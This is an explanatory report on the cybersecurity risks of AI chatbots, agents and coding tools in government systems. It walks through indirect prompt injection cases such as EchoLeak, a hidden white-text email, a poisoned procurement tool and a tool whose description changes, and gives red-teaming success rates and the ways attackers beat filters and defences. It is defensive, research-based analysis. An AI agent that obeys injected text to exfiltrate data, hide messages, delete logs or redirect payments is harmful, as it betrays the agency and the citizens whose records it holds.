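# Cybersecurity risks of frontier AI models, AI agents and AI coding tools in government systems

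## How governments use AI models, agents and coding tools, and where exposure arises

Public bodies now use AI for much of their office work. Civil servants use chatbots to summarise documents, programmers use AI tools to write code, and software agents search files, draft reports and send messages with little supervision. These uses create new ways to steal government data or interrupt government services, and attackers have the same technology.

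On 4 June 2026, a US House of Representatives subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models, agents and AI coding tools are changing cybersecurity. Speaking for Google's threat intelligence group, Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, worried that attackers will find large numbers of software flaws before defenders can fix them, and that agents will let attackers work faster than human security teams can respond.

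### Models, agents and coding tools

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models discussed here are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write software. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the same hearing that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models that nonetheless perform extraordinarily well on cybersecurity tasks. An agency that buys a model to summarise letters may therefore also be buying the ability to find flaws in its network.

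On its own, a model only turns input into output and cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a model connected to tools, data and memory so that it can act towards a goal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, divides an agent into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

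Some of the most popular agents at the US Defense Department draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an operation or exercise, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent to draft a report on a week-long supply exercise and send it to the units that took part.

To plan the task, the model breaks the request into steps: find the exercise logs, work out which deliveries ran late, write the draft and send it. Ordinary software keeps track of these steps and calls the model again after each one. To find the logs, the agent needs a tool. The model produces a structured request, in effect "search this folder for files from these dates", and a separate program runs the search with whatever access rights the agent's account has. The results are the outside data: logs,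 emails from the units and perhaps a page from a supplier's website. The software adds this text to what the model reads before its next step. Memory holds what the agent may need later, such as the officer's preferred format. Finally, the agent calls another tool, the email program, to send the draft.

An attacker can exploit each part. One of those emails might contain text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The agent's account might have access to every mailbox on the network when it needs only the officer's. A false note in memory could cause errors in next month's report as well. Because the agent can send email, a bad output can leave the organization before anyone reads it. A person has to read a plain chatbot's answer and act on it, but an agent can act without that check unless somebody adds it. Pentagon users are supposed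 to review an agent's drafts before submitting them, so much of the safety depends on users reading carefully, even when they are tired.

A coding tool is an AI product that writes or changes software. The simplest ones suggest the next line while a programmer types. The most advanced, called coding agents, read a project's files, run commands and edit the code by themselves. A coding agent's mistakes can last longer than an office agent's because other people keep running the software after the session ends.

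Office agents and coding tools are becoming harder to tell apart. The Pentagon's Agent Designer asks users in plain language what an agent should do, then writes the code for it. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) offered the tool to all 3 million personnel, with "absolutely no coding experience needed". Many people who now produce working software on military networks therefore have no training in judging whether it is safe.

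### What counts as a government system

A government system is any computer system run by or for a public body. In the United States, the rules depend on whose system it is and what it does. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees civilian agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture and the Social Security Administration, and can order them to fix a flaw. National security systems, which serve intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work, follow separate and usually stricter rules. State and local governments run their own networks, and CISA can only advise them, even though they hold police files and operate water supplies.

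A company that operates a system for a federal agency has to meet federal security requirements, but the agency sees less of what happens inside the system than if it ran the system itself. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had a part in 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies said who had built them.

Six terms recur in any discussion of what can go wrong:

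- Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information.
- Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission.
- Availability means that a system works when its users need it.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone break one of those properties.
- A threat is a person, group or event that could cause harm, for instance by exploiting a vulnerability.
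- Risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with how bad it would be.

The logistics officer's agent could fail on any of the first three. It could email the draft to a stranger, report the wrong stock levels, or repeat a search until the server stops responding.

Many government agencies depend on old software. The supplier may have stopped issuing fixes, or staff may delay updates for fear of halting benefit payments, so known vulnerabilities stay open for a long time. This was already dangerous when attackers worked by hand. Joyce testified that attackers now use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before defenders can install the fix.

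Agencies also buy from the same few suppliers, so one flaw can expose many agencies at once. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 102 federal uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The military also depends heavily on Microsoft. The Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced a five-year, $9.7 billion agreement for the company's software.

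Government records are also a concern because people can't choose their tax authority the way they choose a bank, and they can't replace a stolen medical history the way they would a stolen password. Agencies that hold such records already use AI. By Brookings' count, health and medical services make up 45% of the AI uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and law enforcement makes up 54% of those at the Department of Justice.

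### How widely governments use these tools

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, the US military's platform for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 and now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office reported over 1.6 million users by June (CDAO, 2026). In September James Mazol, a senior official, put the number at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom use generative AI "pretty much every day". He said the figure was roughly 80,000 at the start of the second Trump administration (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

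Within days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number, also quoting a top Pentagon official. The two figures conflict if they count the same thing on the same date, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's total may have been a little old, or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people. By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried the platform.

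Agents have spread even faster. Breaking Defense reported in April that personnel built over 103,000 of them in the first five weeks of Agent Designer and ran them in 1.1 million sessions. By June, CDAO was speaking of hundreds of thousands of agents. The early figures average about eleven sessions per agent, which suggests that a few are popular and many are experiments their makers tried a few times. Abandoned experiments still matter for security if they keep their access to data and nobody remembers they exist.

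In April these agents had an authorisation to operate for unclassified work only. Such an authorisation is an official's formal acceptance of the risk after a security review. Mazol said that the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, and in special access programmes, which restrict information even among people with clearances. The Army is planning to use agents for defence. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) described a task force that has mapped out an entire cyber protection team (a unit that defends military networks) consisting of agents.

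Civilian agencies have to list their AI uses each year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies. GovExec reports a 105% increase over 2024, while Brookings reports 69% and counts 41 agencies. The growth rates seem to differ because OMB's total for 2024 was 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply a base of about 2,130. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 entries, about half.

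The inventory probably understates exposure, though. It excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report common commercial products without a separate entry for each use, and those are the products that ordinary staff are most likely to have open all day. The entries that agencies do submit are often incomplete. Agencies class a use as "high-impact" when AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed uses in this class lack some of the required information about how the agency manages the risk.

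Buying AI has become easy for federal agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, launched a shared platform called USAi in August 2025 and began charging for it in September 2026. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), a GSA official said the platform spares agencies months of security paperwork and trials. Central testing could well improve security, since one competent team can test a model more thoroughly than dozens of overstretched ones, but any problem that team misses will affect every agency on the platform. GSA also negotiates government-wide prices, and Will (2026) reported one such agreement in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Agencies are getting recent models too. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that the model was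 added to Anthropic's government platform in early September.

The use of coding tools is harder to count. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the Army asked companies for commercial coding tools that they could deploy across the department, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* described products that could handle multipart engineering tasks with little human intervention. A listing on the contract-tracking site Sweetspot indicates that the department later cancelled the request, so the request is evidence of demand, not of approved use. Developers can also generate code with any of the general-purpose models on GenAI.mil, without a dedicated coding tool.

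Government officials disagree about how closely people should supervise AI systems. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that the department no longer has the staff to keep a person involved in every AI task. Rojas would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges, on networks that the department has analysed and monitors continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep people involved.

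The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, issued jointly by five governments, is more cautious than the Pentagon or Rojas. It says that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure, but advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. The Army's plan for a cyber protection team made up of agents is hard to reconcile with that advice.

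### Three sources of exposure

**AI that government runs** covers the chatbots, agents and coding tools described so far, including those that contractors operate for an agency. An attacker might manipulate the model through what it reads, misuse the agent's access rights, or compromise the supplier. Some failures happen without an attacker, such as when a coding tool writes insecure code and nobody notices. The agency has the most control over these systems because it can choose the model, limit what an agent can access, require a person's approval for risky steps, or decide not to use AI for the task.

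**AI that attackers use.** Even an agency that has never bought an AI product is exposed, because criminals and foreign states use models to find vulnerabilities and automate parts of an intrusion. The agency can't switch off an attacker's model, so it has to rely on fixing flaws quickly, limiting what an intruder can reach and detecting break-ins early. Governments have begun to test how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

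**AI run by others that reaches government systems uninvited.** Companies and private individuals also run agents that can reach government websites as easily as any others. Someone might ask an agent to chase up a permit, and the agent might submit the same form hundreds of times or try to get around a login page. This can happen without the user meaning any harm or the agency agreeing to deal with an agent. The agency's own AI rules offer little protection because they bind its staff and contractors, and neither group runs the agent.

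The same model can appear in more than one of these places. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies in August, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack.

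## How text that an agent reads can take control of it

An outsider may be able to manipulate an AI agent that a government runs just by getting it to read some text, without having a password or exploiting a flaw in the agency's software. Public bodies are exposed to this because they receive text from strangers all day.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to handle its public mailbox. The agent reads each message, looks up the sender's case, drafts a reply and passes difficult messages to a caseworker. It can search old mail, open case files and send email.

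An attacker emails the mailbox with an ordinary question about a late payment. Below it, in white text on a white background, the attacker writes that the assistant must first find every recent message containing bank details and forward them to an outside address "for verification". When the agent opens the email, its software adds all the text, including the hidden paragraph, to the input that already holds the agency's instructions. The model cannot reliably distinguish those instructions from the text of the email. It may still produce a sensible reply most of the time, but sometimes it will produce a request to search for bank details. The software will then run the search and send the results from the agent's own account, so the mail server will process the email as a normal message from an authorised sender.

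Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never deals with the agent directly. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. The attacker's gain depends on what each agent's account can access.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

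Web developers have faced a similar problem. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Older sites built each query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who typed SQL into the "name" box could make the database run it, and so copy or change every record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data even if it contains SQL.

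In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this cure isn't available for language models. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the tokens so far, so it can treat any part of its input as a command. The agency can add a sentence telling the model to treat the email as data, but that sentence is more text in the same input, and the attacker can write text that contradicts it.

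Researchers have still tried to adapt the fix for SQL injection to language models. A method called StruQ, for "structured queries", keeps the task and the data in separate portions of the input and trains the model to ignore commands in the data portion. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked StruQ with a program that learned from its failures, and succeeded in every case they tested. Many of the successful attacks imitated the format of the developer's instructions. The right text could override the separation because the model had only learned it in training.

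David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. A language model can't make that check reliably, so David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

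This argument is about how current models work, and David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. SQL injection had a complete fix, but its history is still discouraging. David C says attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches.

### EchoLeak, a confirmed flaw in an office assistant

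Until May 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw that let an outsider steal data with one email. This office assistant answers questions using a person's mail and documents. Many US federal AI uses run on some version of Copilot, though not necessarily Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Copilot looks up emails and files that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, so a stranger's email could end up beside confidential documents. Instructions in that email could make Copilot copy private data into a web address, and any request to that address would send the data to the attacker's server. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these attacks, had already seen the same trick in a dozen products, but in those the user had to click a link, while EchoLeak worked without a click. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, described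 how the attack combined several bypasses to get past Microsoft's filter for injection attempts and a safeguard that removes suspicious links.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical, SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. Aim Security rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, which also carried Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Customers did not have to do anything to get the fix, but for about four months an agency using the product depended entirely on Microsoft to provide it.

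Attackers seem to be trying indirect injection more often. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. These detections are of attempts, many of which fail. Researchers also keep finding new ways to attack agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser agent to an agent's memory.

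### How often attacks succeed in tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which later became CAISI and then CAISSI, published tests of what it called agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools such as email and banking. In each test the agent received a legitimate task and came across planted text containing instructions to do something harmful. Staff counted a hijack if the agent followed those instructions.

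The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and measuring them on others. These succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for.

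That model and the 81% figure are long out of date, but the jump from 11% is still instructive. Both tests used the same model, and the 11% figure was low mostly because the attacks were old.

The security company Gray Swan, together with AI developers and the British and American institutes, then ran a much larger test as a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 frontier models. To count, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of this in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to suspect anything until the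 deadline passes.

Participants found 8,648 successful attacks, including some against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models weren't reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

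Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But the rates average over thousands of clumsy attempts, and a skilled attacker would do better than the average participant. The organisers also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to fool.

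The competition also tested whether attacks carry over from one model to another. Forty-four attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks from the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes of wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on one model and have a decent chance against an agency that uses another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concluded that comparisons like this can help buyers choose a model.

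Newer models resist attacks of this kind much better. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from its competitions against recent models. The attacks succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, which agencies can use through Anthropic's government platform.

The same document reports a far worse result from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. This repeats the 2025 pattern on a model almost two years newer.

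The new attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's filters send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all of the successful attacks came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. So a safeguard against misuse for hacking had increased exposure to hijacking. An agency should care about the rate for the whole product, since that is what it will be using.

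Anthropic calls Shade's conditions highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Even so, no developer seems to have stopped every attack. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's recent Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why single-attempt rates mislead

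A 2% success rate sounds tolerable until one remembers that anybody can write to a public mailbox a hundred times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. It passes 50% at the 35th email. At the 0.5% success rate that participants achieved against Opus 4.5, the chance is 39% after a hundred attempts and more than 99% after a thousand.

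The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts affect one another or at least share causes. In the US institute's 2025 tests, staff tried five harmful tasks once each and then 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success for every task, 25 attempts would have made success practically certain.

The formula fails here because the 57% was an average over tasks for which the agent was easy to hijack and tasks for which it was hard. Repeating an attack that almost never works doesn't help much, so an attacker gains more by trying different attacks. In an extreme case, a 2% average could mean that two attacks out of a hundred always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picked one at random and sent it a hundred times would then have a 2% chance of success, while one who sent each attack once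 would be certain to succeed.

The formula comes closer to the measured rates when rates are low and attempts are few. The first three columns of figures below are Gray Swan's measurements from Anthropic's system card, and the last is the formula's result using the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
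| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The formula's results are approximate, especially for Fable 5.1, because the first column is rounded. Among other developers' models, the best reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The formula can also underestimate the defender's risk. It assumes that p stays fixed, but an attacker who sees what failed can write a better email next time. On several models in the competition, successes jumped when somebody found a template that worked widely. But David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so an agency that logs failed tool calls may catch them early. When many agencies use the same model, their risks are linked, because an email that works on one mailbox agent will probably work on others like it.

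The useful figure for a buyer is the attack success rate over many varied attempts by someone who knows the product. Developers don't always publish it. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 included prompt injection results but didn't show how they changed over repeated attempts.

### Which defences hold up

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, some against injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, machine learning and an online contest with more than 500 people. More than 90% of attacks then got past most of the defences.

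Filters are the easiest defence to add. A separate, usually smaller model scans incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. This stops crude attacks such as "ignore previous instructions", but the adapted attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One successful attack was a note saying that, under company policy, staff must log any calendar change by deleting a certain tracking file. The note doesn't look malicious out of context, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block plenty of genuine mail, a serious problem for an agency that has to answer the public. Anthropic's filters did better, cutting the new Shade attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

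Another simple measure is to mark the outside text as untrusted, or to repeat the user's request after it to keep the agent on the original task. When these methods were tested against a fixed list of attacks, as few as 1% succeeded, but more than 95% succeeded once the attacks were adapted to the defences. A typical successful attack presented the harmful action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, so emphasising that task did not help.

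Developers can also train a model to ignore injected commands. The agency pays nothing extra for this, but it can't do the training itself and has to trust the developer's results. Standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Yet training must account for some of the large differences between model families in the competition. Fable 5.1's clean record on the requests it answered itself is encouraging, but Gray Swan trained the older Shade attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. If Gray Swan prepared the newer version the same way, the attacks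 in that test weren't adapted to Fable 5.1.

A more ingenious defence, MELON, runs the model twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model still tries to take the same actions, the material must be causing them, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who didn't know about MELON beat it 76% of the time. Those who did know succeeded 95% of the time by telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only writing a summary.

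A caseworker who has to approve each risky step would presumably notice bank details going to a stranger, but only if they read what they approve. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, according to the security company Penligent. A caseworker with three hundred drafts to clear is unlikely to be more careful, and the US Department of Agriculture's security lead has said that the department lacks the staff to involve a person in every AI task. Approval also fails if the person relies on the agent's account of what it did, because a skilled attacker will hide the attack there. The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and attachments.

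Attackers can sometimes avoid triggering an approval request. SmarterArticles described a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool advertised as a source of random facts later changed its description. The new description made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

The remaining approach is to assume that some injections will work and limit what they can do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. For example, a model reading email from the public shouldn't be able to search the agency's case files, because members of the public can't.

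In the benefits agency, a model with no tools could read incoming mail and fill in a short form with the case number and the type of request. Ordinary software would check that the case belonged to the sender and choose the next step from a fixed list. The hidden paragraph about bank details would then fail, because the model reading it couldn't search for or send anything. The attacker could still cause a false entry on the form, so the agency might handle a request wrongly. According to Willison's analysis of EchoLeak, data theft of that kind needs private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out, so removing any one of them prevents it. The agency could, for instance, let the agent write only to the address already on a claimant's file.

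These designs make agents less useful. Staff want an agent that reads a complicated letter, consults the file and writes a full answer, but combining those abilities is dangerous. Programmers also have to decide in advance which actions each kind of message may trigger, and any exception added for convenience can make the agent vulnerable again.

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, but none of these separated untrusted text from powerful tools, so their results give no failure rate for this approach. The case for it is mainly logical, since no wording in an attacker's email can give a program access that it doesn't have. Dziemian and colleagues also call for such designs, because the same attacks worked on so many models.

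Anthropic's "auto mode" is a partial step in this direction. It combines the company's filters with a second model that blocks dangerous actions. In 110 browser scenarios, it cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of attempts to none. However, the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the blocker would withstand attacks designed to beat it. The blocker also relies on a model's judgement, which removing a permission does not. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job if an agency can neither remove the permission nor tolerate the remaining risk.

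## How an agent's access rights turn a small compromise into a large one

An attacker who takes control of an agent can do whatever the agent's account can do. If the agent can read one mailbox, so can the attacker, who can also take money if the agent can approve payments. An agent can do just as much damage by mistake. Security staff therefore try to apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, but this is unusually hard to do for agents.

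### How agents get access, and why they get too much

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login, as agents on officials' own computers often do. The agent then opens files and sends messages as that employee, and other systems can't distinguish between the two. It can also reach everything the employee can, including records unrelated to the task.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It gives the agent its own identity, but one agent often serves many people. If forty officers share a procurement agent and each deals with different suppliers, the agent's account needs access to the files on every supplier. Any of the officers may then be able to reach the others' files by asking the agent.

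An agent usually presents a key or a token when it calls another system. A key is a long string of characters, and the other system accepts requests from anyone who has it. A token is similar but usually expires, and it can list what its holder may do. According to *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

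Developers grant much of this excess access for convenience. If an agent has too little access, it stops partway through a job and the developer hears about it, but nobody complains when it has too much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Staff also add permissions for new tasks and rarely remove the old ones.

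Agents are also less predictable than ordinary software. A payroll program runs the same queries every month, so an administrator can list them. An agent told to "sort out the late deliveries" might need the contract files, the warehouse database or neither. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable".

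Employees often have too much access as well, but most never open the files they don't need. An agent might open them, because it tries many routes to its goal. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

### The procurement agent

The Australian guidance came out in May 2026 as joint advice from the five governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contract files. Staff review these permissions only once, when they first deploy the agent. Over time, other agents start to rely on the first agent's output.

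Suppose an attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, such as a currency converter from an outside company. The converter has no access to contracts or payments, so a security reviewer would probably approve it quickly. But the agent reads what it returns. The compromised converter returns a price in dollars and a note that the supplier has changed banks and the agent must update the contract before paying. The note is a prompt injection. The agent follows it, changes the account number in the contract and approves the next invoice.

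The finance system checks that the request came from the procurement agent and that the agent may approve payments. Both checks pass, so it raises no alert. The log records an ordinary payment approved by the account that approves payments every day. The organisation may not notice anything wrong until the real supplier reports that it hasn't been paid.

This makes the agent a confused deputy. Neither the attacker nor the converter could approve a payment, but the agent could, and the finance system checked only the agent's rights. A stronger password would not have helped, because the agent itself sent the request.

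Sometimes an attacker can ask the agent directly instead of hiding an instruction. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them and leaves investigators with less evidence.

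Narrower access would have prevented the payment fraud. If the procurement agent had been able to read contracts but not change them, it could not have saved the false account number. The organisation could also have used one agent to check invoices and another that could pay only accounts already on file.

### How a compromise spreads

Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts. If an administrator withdraws a permission at noon, an agent that started at nine may keep using it all afternoon. The guidance describes a customer support agent that relies on a scheduling component from another company. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request, because the agent still relies on the earlier approval.

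Shared and long-lived keys also make a theft harder to trace and stop. Suppose five agents share a key that is valid for a year. A thief who steals it from the least protected agent can act as any of the five for up to a year. The log won't show which agent made a request. Cancelling the key stops all five agents, so staff may hesitate to do it even when they suspect a theft.

An attacker who steals an agent's key can impersonate the agent without having to fool its model, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests offers no protection. Security software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss the intruder, because agents do so many different things that it is hard to define what is normal.

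Weak separation between agents lets an attacker move from one to the next. In the customer support example, few barriers separate the support agent from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves into those agents, reads customer data and manipulates payments.

Agents can also spread a compromise by acting on each other's output without checking it. If a payment agent pays every invoice that the procurement agent marks as approved, anyone who controls the procurement agent can make payments, even if that agent's account has no access to the bank. An administrator who reviews each agent's permissions separately will miss this, so the review has to include everything an agent can cause other agents to do.

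Accidental errors can spread the same way. Suppose a department uses three agents to restock a warehouse. One looks up stock levels, another decides what to order and a third places the order. The stock database fails to respond, and the first agent's model fills the gap with a plausible number, 40 units instead of 4,000. The second agent cannot detect that this is a guess, so the third orders thousands of units that nobody needs, without any agent exceeding its permissions.

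### Why the logs may not show who caused an action

An investigator would have to work backwards through the warehouse agents' logs. The ordering agent's log contains a request from the planning agent, whose log contains a stock figure from the lookup agent. The database failure could appear only in the lookup agent's log, which might be on another system or in another format. The Five Eyes agencies add that agents' logs can be enormous and repetitive, and that the same prompt can produce different actions, so running the task again may not reproduce the error.

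If the agent used an employee's login, the log records the employee as having placed the order, even if the employee never saw it. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. A government needs that proof when an auditor asks who authorised a payment.

### Giving agents their own identities and smaller permissions

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity. The agent holds a private key, which it never shares, and other systems have the matching public key. When the agent connects, the other system sends it a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key, and the system uses the public key to check the signature. Someone who copies the exchange can't reuse it, because the next number will be different.

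The guidance also calls for a registry of approved agents and for denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. A registry would at least help the Pentagon find agents that their makers have abandoned.

The agent still has to get its identity from somewhere, and keeping a permanent secret in a file would bring back the old problem. SPIFFE, one of the standards NIST is considering, avoids this. Supporting software first checks what the running program is and where it is running, a step called attestation. If the program matches an approved entry, the software issues it a short-lived identity. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that short-lived identities suit agents, which may run for only minutes and act for several people in one task.

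Tokens can be equally brief. The procurement agent might receive one that only lets it read a single contract for five minutes, so a thief who finds the token in a log the next day can't use it. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, supports such tokens, and its Rich Authorization Requests extension allows permissions to be specified in detail. Another extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, requires the agent to prove with a private key that the token belongs to it, so a thief who has only the token can't use it even during the five minutes.

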